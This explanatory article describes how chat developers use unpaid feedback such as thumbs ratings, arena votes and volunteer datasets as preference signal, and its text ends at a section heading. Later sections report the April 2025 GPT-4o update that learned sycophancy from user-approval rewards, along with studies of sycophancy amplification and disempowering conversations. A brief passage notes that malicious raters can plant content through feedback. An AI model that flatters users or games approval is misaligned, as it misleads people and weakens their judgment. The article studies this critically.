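# Unpaid User Feedback and Volunteer Data as Sources of Human Preference Signal

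## What a preference signal is and who provides it without pay

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that its developer has trained further to answer requests. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Most requests have many acceptable answers, and people like some better than others. A preference signal is any evidence of which answer a person likes better, or of whether they like an answer at all. Developers use this evidence to train models to write more of the answers people prefer, and to find out which of several models people prefer.

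Paid annotators supply part of this evidence, and unpaid people supply the rest. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, visitors to a public website vote between two anonymous models, and volunteers write and rank replies for open datasets. Many more people talk to a chatbot whose operator keeps the transcript. How a developer can use this data depends on the steps it uses to train a model.

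### From text prediction to a chat model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. A pre-trained model holds a great deal of information but is a poor conversation partner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, and finally where the year 2009 falls in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training steps, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

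Those later steps together bear the name post-training. Their standard order goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2022.

The developer starts with supervised fine-tuning, which means collecting prompts with good answers and training the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token objective as before. Paid writers used to write these answers, but according to Lambert, text from stronger models has largely replaced theirs.

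Next, the developer collects preference signals by having the fine-tuned model write two answers to the same prompt and asking a person which one is better. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up a preference pair. The developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. The number estimates how much people would like the answer. Nobody could pay people to read every answer written during training, so the reward model scores them instead.

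In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it learned from, so a language model that drifts too far will get high scores that are unreliable.

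Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

Human preference is now one reward among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, says the company tries to reward answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, and language models now make some of the judgments people used to make. The share of the newest models' preference data that comes from humans is not public. Lambert reports that the leading developers still regard their human data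 as a competitive advantage.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Both the reward model and DPO (in its usual form) rest on an old formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into scores. Each competitor has one strength score, a for A and b for B, and the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is the constant 2.718. Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then e^2 is about 7.39, e^1 is about 2.72, and A should win 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73% of the votes. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

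In practice, the votes are known and the scores have to be estimated from them. If A has won 75 of 100 votes against B, the estimated gap between their scores is about 1.1. With many competitors, a computer searches for the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes most probable.

The formula is used to rank models and to train reward models. For ranking, A and B are two models, and each has a single score across all prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks models this way, using votes from visitors to its website (now called Arena). It fixes one model's score at zero, since only differences between scores matter. For a reward model, A and B are two answers to the same prompt. A neural network reads the prompt and an answer and outputs the score, so it can score answers nobody has voted on. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that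 the formula gives to the person's actual choice. If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1, this loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

All this assumes that a single number can describe how good something is. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time, regardless of how people actually vote. Lambert warns that measured preferences may not be this consistent, especially in more complicated settings. The formula also can't represent two groups of people who want different things. It would rate two answers that each please half of the voters as equally strong, just as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

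### Four questions to ask of an unpaid channel

Preference signals differ in whether the judgment is explicit or implicit, whether it is absolute or a comparison, whether the person knows that a developer will train on it, and what the person gets in return.

Feedback is explicit when the user gives a judgment on purpose, by voting or pressing a button, and implicit when somebody infers the judgment from what the user writes or does next. The distinction comes from research on search engines. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) distinguishes the two by the person's purpose, since people who give implicit feedback are doing their own task and may not know that their behaviour is being treated as a judgment. By this definition, a user who tells a chatbot that its answer is too long gives implicit feedback, because the user wants a shorter answer and is not trying to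 rate the model. Other implicit signals carry even less information. Lambert's examples include the time someone spends on a page, closing the tab, and asking the same question again.

An absolute judgment rates one answer alone, as good or bad or 7 out of 10. A comparative judgment ranks two or more answers. Most work on preferences uses comparisons because people are thought to find comparing easier than scoring, though *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes this as an assumption. Chiang and colleagues add that thousands of strangers will not share a grading scale, so one person's 7 may be another person's 5, whereas "this one is better" needs no scale. The winner of a comparison may still be a bad answer, though Arena's "both are bad" button recovers some of that information. A comparison is already a preference pair, so it is easy to use as training data. To use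 a single thumbs-down, a developer must either find a better-rated answer to the same prompt or use an algorithm that learns from one-sided labels, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Lambert mentions as a less explored alternative.

Feedback can be explicit or implicit, and either kind can be absolute or comparative. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats these distinctions as separate dimensions. A thumbs rating is explicit and absolute, while an arena vote is explicit and comparative. A complaint in the next message is implicit and absolute. Someone who asks for a second version of an answer and then copies it may have made an implicit comparison.

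People who provide feedback differ in how much they know about how their data will be used. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) told every volunteer who wrote or rated data for *OpenAssistant Conversations* that the dataset would be public. Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes determine its rankings and that conversations, without identifying details, may go into research datasets and to the companies that make the models. Ordinary chat products put this information in the privacy policy. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* examined the policies of six American developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. A person can therefore know that they are rating an answer without knowing what the rating, or the conversation around it, will be used to train.

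People who provide feedback without pay often get nothing in return beyond the service they were already using. Volunteers get points, a place on a leaderboard and the satisfaction of having helped. A few projects give users free access to a model or service in return for their data. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and one on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but before they could chat they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data and then confirm a second time. The researchers kept the transcripts and collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. The users were unpaid, but the researchers had to pay OpenAI for every answer, and they suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 because they could not afford to run it.

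### What the buyer controls in contracted work

Contracted data are ratings, comparisons or written answers that people are paid to produce for a developer. The developer can choose the prompts, or at least the subjects, to cover areas where its model is weak, such as legal questions or Portuguese. It also decides which model writes the answers. Lambert stresses the value of answers from a recent version of the model in training, because feedback on another model's habits transfers less well. The developer and the vendor then agree on written instructions that include priorities and corner cases. The data arrive in weekly batches, and the developer treats the first weeks as calibration and expects to discard a larger share of the data from them.

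Checking raters requires knowing who they are and having enough of each person's work to judge. Chiang and colleagues compare their own Arena data with the data Anthropic collected from its raters. The Anthropic data contain 338,704 conversations from 143 people, on average more than a thousand each. The Arena data of January 2024 contain 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, fewer than three each. A vendor can see from a thousand judgments whether a rater is careless, contradicts colleagues or always picks the longer answer, but can check very little from an anonymous visitor's three. Volunteer projects fall somewhere in between. Kilcher and colleagues did not pay or select their contributors, but they gave them written guidelines and had moderators review flagged messages.

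The control that comes with paying raters has a drawback besides its cost. Paid raters usually have no use for the answers they judge, while someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a broken script wants the answer to work. Lambert lists as open questions whether preferences that people express at work carry over to users at all, and whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own taste. He also raises an opposing concern, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, that perhaps the person who writes a prompt should not judge the answers, because people reward answers that agree with them. A buyer of contracted data can have different people write the prompts and judge the answers, but feedback from a chat product nearly always comes from the person who asked.

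### One request and the records it leaves

Suppose someone asks for a message telling their landlord that the heating has been off since Monday. Answer A is three friendly sentences. Answer B is a formal letter with a paragraph on the tenancy agreement. The person prefers A. The table shows, in simplified form, what each channel would store from this exchange.

| Channel | What the record would hold | Kind of judgment |
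|---|---|---|
| Thumbs button | The request, answer B and a thumbs-down | Explicit, absolute |
| Choice between two answers in a chat product | The request, both answers, and the choice of A | Explicit, comparative |
| Arena vote | The request, both answers, the names of the two models, and a vote for A | Explicit, comparative |
| Next message | The request, answer B, and the reply "Too stiff, he's a friend of mine" | Implicit, absolute |
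| Behaviour | The request, answer B, a click for a new version, answer A, and a click on "copy" | Implicit, comparative |
| Volunteer dataset | The request, several replies (written by other volunteers), quality labels and a rank for each reply | Explicit, both kinds |
| Conversation log | The request, answer B, the time, and perhaps a coarse location | None |
| Contracted comparison | The request, both answers, a grade on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", the rater's notes and identity | Explicit, comparative |

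A developer could turn the product and arena choices, the ranked replies and the contracted comparison into preference pairs almost unchanged. The conversion would reduce the contracted grade to a simple choice between answers. Lambert notes that in Anthropic's early work, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model learned only which answer had won.

The thumbs-down doesn't record anything about answer A or show whether the problem was the tone, the length or the paragraph on the tenancy agreement. The user's next message states the problem plainly, but somebody has to find it in the conversation. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) uses a language model to find such remarks and sort them into five categories. The clicks need the most interpretation, since the user may have copied answer A to show a friend an example of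 bad chatbot writing.

A bare conversation log contains no judgments. Chiang and colleagues call LMSYS-Chat-1M, their group's earlier collection of a million conversations, unsuitable for direct use in ranking models because it lacks preferences. A log can still supply examples for supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model on the raw WildChat conversations, and it scored slightly higher than two other open models of the same size on a standard test of chat ability. The model learned to imitate the answers of OpenAI's models, including answers that users had disliked.

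## Thumbs ratings in chat products

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rating takes a second and costs the developer almost nothing, but it is weak evidence because one person has judged one answer and usually hasn't explained why.

### From the click to the training example

If the tenant with the broken heating presses thumbs-down under the formal letter in ChatGPT, a window opens where the tenant can give a reason. According to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), in May 2023 this window had a text box, with checkboxes for whether the answer was harmful, untrue or unhelpful. A year later it offered a list of ready-made categories. Users could not change a rating once they had submitted it, so the thumbs-down would stay even if the landlord later responded to the letter by apologizing and sending a plumber.

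When a user rates a response in Claude, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, along with the user's custom styles and preferences, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?* It doesn't keep the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the chat. For business customers, it also keeps the model settings. Anthropic may use this data for research or training after removing the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

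Removing the ID protects the user, but it could make it harder to filter out careless or hostile raters. Developers need to know which ratings came from the same person to do this, so they must either filter before removing the ID or replace it with an anonymous label.

Companies with commercial chatbots say little about how they filter feedback. Meta has given more detail about BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it put on a public website in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers used conversations and ratings from that site to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They removed identifying details and tested a filter that dropped all ratings from users who seemed unreliable. They used the thumbs ratings and multiple-choice reasons but left out the free-text comments. Each training example contained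 the conversation so far, the chatbot's answer and a label of good or bad.

### What companies do with the ratings

The most direct use of thumbs ratings is to find failures. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Staff can look for patterns in these answers and collect better data on the problem. Cooper and Zafiroglu give the example of GPT-4, for which OpenAI took answers that ChatGPT users had marked as non-factual, added labelled comparisons to supply the preference pairs, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

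Ratings are better at revealing some failures than others, and ChatGPT's buttons mostly drew complaints about quality. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and asked those who had written comments why. Most wanted to improve the system's performance or report a bug. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT and had run a competition for them, with prizes of $500 in credits for its paid service.

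Companies also use ratings to compare versions of a model. In an A/B test, the developer gives a small, randomly chosen group of users a new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups on thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. It runs these tests after its own checks and before a full launch.

Finally, the developer can turn ratings into a reward, so that training makes well-rated answers more likely. OpenAI did this in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew because the model had become too flattering. Misleading ratings do more damage in training than in a search for failures, because nobody checks each rating before it influences the model.

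### How often people rate

No large commercial chatbot company appears to have published the share of answers its users rate. The fullest public figures come from BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations held between August and November 2022, containing about 2.8 million chatbot answers. All the users were adults in the United States who had agreed to the release of their conversations. About 31% of users rated something, and 19% of conversations contained at least one rating.

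*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of ratings were thumbs-up across roughly 60,000 rated ChatGPT answers from June 2024 to June 2025. It does not report how often users rate answers.

| Product | Share of answers rated | Thumbs-up as a share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | About 4.5% | About 51% |
| BlenderBot 3, in a later comparison | 3.8% | 57% |
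| BlenderBot 3x, in the same comparison | 4.9% | 71% |
| ChatGPT, June 2024 to June 2025 | Not published | 86% |

The ChatGPT sample allows a rough estimate of the missing rating rate. It contains one conversation in 10,000, so its 60,000 rated answers imply about 600 million across the product over the year. Users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, about five times as many as a year earlier. If they sent an average of 1 to 1.5 billion a day over the year, they rated between one and two answers per thousand. The true rate must be higher, because the sample includes only ratings that the user followed with another message, but it is probably still well below BlenderBot's.

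Surveys give much larger numbers, but they measure something different. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs buttons, and about half of those said they rated answers in at least half their sessions. But they recruited many of the respondents through a screening question about giving feedback, and the rest partly through forums for AI enthusiasts. They warn that the sample does not represent ChatGPT users or the users who rate.

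### Who presses the button

The people who rate probably aren't a random sample of users. If they were, a low rate would matter little, since a company with hundreds of millions of users would still have plenty of data. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating, although the association was weak. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback in the interface, about a third said they hadn't known they could.

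A user's opinion of an answer also affects whether they rate it. BlenderBot provides unusually good evidence of this because Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of its answers to users, both rated and unrated. Three crowdworkers judged each answer, and the majority decided. They considered 83% of the answers good, while only about half of users' ratings were positive.

The crowdworkers' verdicts on each kind of answer were as follows.

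| What users had done | Answers | Crowdworkers who judged the sample called good |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |

When the four kinds of thumbs-down are weighted by their size, the crowdworkers approved of about 49% of the answers that users had disliked. The ratings did carry information, since the workers approved of a far larger share of the liked answers. But a single thumbs-down was close to a coin toss as a guide to what three other people would think. The users may have been right in some of these cases, since only they knew what they had wanted from the chatbot.

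The same numbers can be used to measure self-selection. By the crowdworkers' standard, users rated about 7% of the bad answers and about 3% of the good ones. Disappointed users were roughly twice as likely to rate an answer, which is why half the ratings were negative even though most of the answers were fine. Nobody has published a similar check on ChatGPT, so it is impossible to say how much of its 86% reflects the quality of the answers and how much reflects the habits of the people who rate them.

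This can make comparisons between models misleading. In a made-up example, models A and B each write 100,000 answers, and each satisfies its users 80% of the time. Daily users rate 4% of answers, whether they like them or not. Occasional users rate 4% of the answers that disappoint them but only 0.5% of those that satisfy them. Model A has mostly occasional users, and model B has mostly daily ones.

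| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to daily users | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Answers to occasional users | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Answers that satisfied the user | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Thumbs-up from daily + occasional users | 640 + 320 = 960 | 2,560 + 80 = 2,640 |
| Thumbs-down from daily + occasional users | 160 + 640 = 800 | 640 + 160 = 800 |
| Approval rate | 55% | 77% |

Model B looks far better, though the two are equally good. A developer that could tell daily users from occasional ones could discover this by comparing the groups separately, because both models get 80% approval from daily users and 33% from occasional users. The developer still couldn't tell from the ratings that occasional users were satisfied 80% of the time, because satisfied people in that group rarely press the button.

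An A/B test removes part of the problem because random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of users. The comparison can still mislead if the new version changes people's willingness to rate. A warmer tone, for instance, might prompt satisfied users to press thumbs-up more often without satisfying more people. Both versions also need a similar mix of requests. Chatterji and colleagues found that people gave better ratings when they asked ChatGPT for information or advice than when they asked it to carry out a task, so approval can change when people use the product differently.

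Sparse ratings also make small differences hard to detect. With approval near 86%, a test needs roughly 19,000 ratings for each version to reliably detect a one-point difference (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). If users rate one or two answers per thousand, collecting those ratings takes 10 to 20 million answers per version. ChatGPT writes that many in minutes, but a small company may never produce that many.

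Collecting more thumbs ratings doesn't solve the problem that only one person sees each answer. If a tenant dislikes a formal letter the chatbot wrote, the developer can't tell whether the letter is bad or the tenant is hard to please. Paid projects can give the same answer to several raters and measure how often they agree.

### Training on one rating at a time

A developer can train a classifier on thumbs ratings, even though they are not preference pairs. A neural network reads the conversation and the answer and outputs the probability that a person would approve. The loss works as it does for a reward model. If the network predicted a thumbs-up with 90% confidence, the loss is 0.11 when the user pressed thumbs-up and 2.30 when the user pressed thumbs-down. The trained classifier can then score answers that nobody has rated.

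Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the language model on single ratings directly. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with some reference point. As in DPO, a frozen copy of the starting model serves as a baseline. For each rated answer, the method computes

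r = log(probability of the answer under the current model / probability under the frozen copy)

A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. KTO compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the current model has moved from the frozen copy on average. The losses are

thumbs-up: w₁ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

thumbs-down: w₂ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Take β and both weights as 1, z as 0.2, and an answer with r = 1, which the model now finds about 2.7 times as likely as before. If the user liked it, the loss is 1 − σ(0.8), or 0.31. If the user disliked it, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes the answer's probability down.

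The weights matter because ratings are rarely balanced. When 86% of ratings are thumbs-up, a developer would have to weight each thumbs-down about six times as heavily to give both kinds equal influence. Because σ is nearly flat at both ends, an example that contradicts the model very strongly has little effect on it. This limits the damage from mistaken clicks, but it may also keep the model from learning from the correct ratings it most needs.

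Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat methods that use pairs, for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Their main comparisons used existing preference data split into good and bad answers, so the results are only weak evidence of how KTO would perform on ratings from a self-selected group of users. KTO does not need pairs, but a model trained on ratings from unrepresentative users will learn their tastes.

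There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on real thumbs ratings. OpenAI did not describe the formula or weight of the thumbs signal it used in its GPT-4o update. Meta's older experiment is still a better guide to what ratings can add because Meta published the numbers.

### What the ratings added to BlenderBot

Xu and colleagues first trained one classifier on the 94,428 user ratings and another on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers, then tested both on answers where three annotators had agreed. The classifier trained on user ratings was right 80.7% of the time, and the one trained on paid labels was right 88.8% of the time. Combining the paid labels with filtered user ratings raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The test somewhat favours the paid labels because annotators also supplied the correct answers. A classifier that perfectly predicted users' own satisfaction would still be marked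 wrong wherever users and annotators disagreed.

Next, the researchers trained a small, 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 in several ways. They taught it to imitate good answers as usual. For bad answers they used Cringe loss, which trains the model to give each token of the bad answer a lower probability than another token it had rated as likely. They evaluated the model's answers by the classifier's ratings and by their overlap with answers written by experts.

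| Training data added | Classifier's approval | Overlap with expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All the chatbot's own answers, good and bad alike | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Only the answers that users had rated | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| All answers, labelled by a classifier trained on user ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| All answers, labelled by a classifier trained on paid labels, user ratings and safety data | 90.4% | 17.48 |
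| The same, with a second round on the new model's answers | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training on the rated answers alone helped little. The ratings became useful once a classifier trained on them had labelled the millions of answers that users left unrated. The approval column needs some caution because the same classifier that labelled most of the training data also scored the results. Overlap with expert answers, which is measured without the classifier, rose much less.

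The team then applied three rounds of this training to the full 175-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's answers, against 85.3% for the original. On the public website, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's answers and 2.12% of the old one's, while thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. Both groups preferred the new model, but the website test covered only 957 conversations. Crowdworkers also marked the new model's answers as nonsensical less often than the old one's, whereas users did so slightly more often. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from users, because the final training used the paid labels as well.

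The small model's ratings improved after training with the classifier, but its share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Users had marked only about one answer in a thousand as inappropriate, so the training included few examples of unsafe behaviour. The researchers raised the share of safe replies above 99% by separately teaching the model to decline certain subjects with a prepared reply and penalizing it for using that reply in harmless conversations.

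### Hostile users and ratings in bad faith

Many of BlenderBot's visitors came to provoke it. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. Crowdworkers judged only 45.5% of the human messages in these conversations to be good, compared with 75.4% in the others. Publicity probably caused some of the hostility, since a small trial before the launch, with users recruited through advertisements, had produced far less of it and fewer conversations about Meta and its chief executive.

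Hostile users gave better feedback than their conversations would suggest. Crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the answers these users had liked, compared with 91.7% of those liked in ordinary conversations, and the researchers concluded that much of the hostile users' feedback was probably sincere. Hostile users gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of answers, compared with 2.6% in ordinary conversations.

To remove the rest, the team trained a classifier on part of the ratings and used it to predict the others. If a user's ratings disagreed with the predictions too often, the team dropped everything that user had rated. This raised accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. The method also can't distinguish sincere people with unusual tastes from saboteurs, a flaw that the accuracy figure doesn't reflect. For the final training, the team also removed positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages.

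Such filters catch people who rate at random or consistently reward offensive answers. They are less reliable at catching a few careful raters who behave normally most of the time, and malicious raters can plant content of their choosing in a model trained on their feedback.

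## What happened when user approval became a training target

User feedback can steer a model badly even after a developer filters out hostile raters, because sincere users like hearing that they are right. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them at the expense of accuracy and sometimes of their own interests. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

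### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For these updates, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one candidate model. The April candidate combined changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. The feedback change added a reward computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had already been using such ratings in training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the company posted the week it withdrew the update, lists them among the signals it uses to teach models its rules of behaviour.

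The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

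Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, looked fine, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the other results were good.

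User approval was both one of the rewards in training and what the A/B test measured. A model that has learned to please users will probably please the users in a test group too, so the A/B test was a poor check on this fault.

OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The company called these conclusions an early assessment. Neither post compared the model with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

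### How a flattering answer overtakes an accurate one

Suppose the tenant with the broken heating asks whether to stop paying rent, and plainly hopes for a yes. An accurate answer explains that this could lead to eviction and suggests writing to the landlord first. A flattering answer says that the landlord has it coming. In this made-up example, the primary reward gives the accurate answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. The thumbs reward, which predicts how users would rate each answer, gives them 0.70 and 0.95. The developer multiplies each reward by a weight and adds them up:

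total = (v × primary reward) + (w × thumbs reward)

The accurate answer leads by 0.20v − 0.25w, so the flattering answer overtakes it once w is more than 0.8 times v.

To turn these totals into behaviour, the example uses the standard idealized rule for how training responds to rewards, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) also use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's total reward and β is how strongly training responds to reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The table assumes that β is 10 and that the model gave the flattering answer 20% of the time before training.

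| Rewards in use | v | w | Total, accurate answer | Total, flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Thumbs reward added | 1 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 8% |
| Primary reward weakened | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 10% |
| Both changes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 23% |

With either change alone, the accurate answer still scores higher, and training makes flattery rarer than it was at the start. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher and training makes flattery more common. The difference is only 0.02, but harder training magnifies the effect, and with β at 100 the model would flatter the tenant 65% of the time. Something like this could explain how OpenAI combined several changes that had each tested well and got a bad model.

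Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light training pressure, sycophancy grows when answers that agree with a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under heavy pressure, the average matters less because a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy.

They also checked how often public reward models meet this condition. They took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. For 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Taking more samples made the model agree with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on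 the rest.

### How people rate answers that take their side

OpenAI's account assumes that users tend to reward agreement. Experiments support this, although the effect on ratings is modest. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of the poster's actions or sided with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

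In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment with 801 people. They repeated the imagined conflicts but told some participants that a person had written the reply. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply in each experiment, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
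|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that did more harm to their judgment. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. People who believed that a human had written the reply rated it higher, but labeling the reply as human-written did not affect how much a sycophantic reply changed their minds.

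The quality ratings rose by only 9 to 15%. A developer would still have to worry about a gap of that size, since training can turn small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. The experiments have limits, though. All the participants lived in the United States, and they answered a survey rather than deciding whether to press a button. The experiments also had no neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took attempts at neutrality as approval. Their figures therefore compare approval with disapproval.

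### How Claude users rated harmful conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team half from Anthropic, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had given thumbs ratings between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation might leave the user with false beliefs, hand the user's moral judgments to the model, or let the model make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. In some conversations, for example, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

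Across subject areas, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems. Such conversations are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

The ratings were different when a transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Someone who now believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it. Users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, or had let it judge for them, gave far fewer thumbs-up, and many of them expressed regret (one recurring phrase was "it wasn't me").

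These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A user may have liked a conversation's warmth or length and given no thought to the part the classifier flagged. Users who leave ratings are also not typical of all users.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would also prefer disempowering answers. They wrote 360 conversations meant to elicit such answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the highest-scoring one. The share of disempowering answers selected changed little when there were more answers to choose from. The reward model did not show the strong preference that the raw ratings suggest, but using it in training would not have fixed the problem either. The model that labelled the answers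 was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

### Training on simulated users

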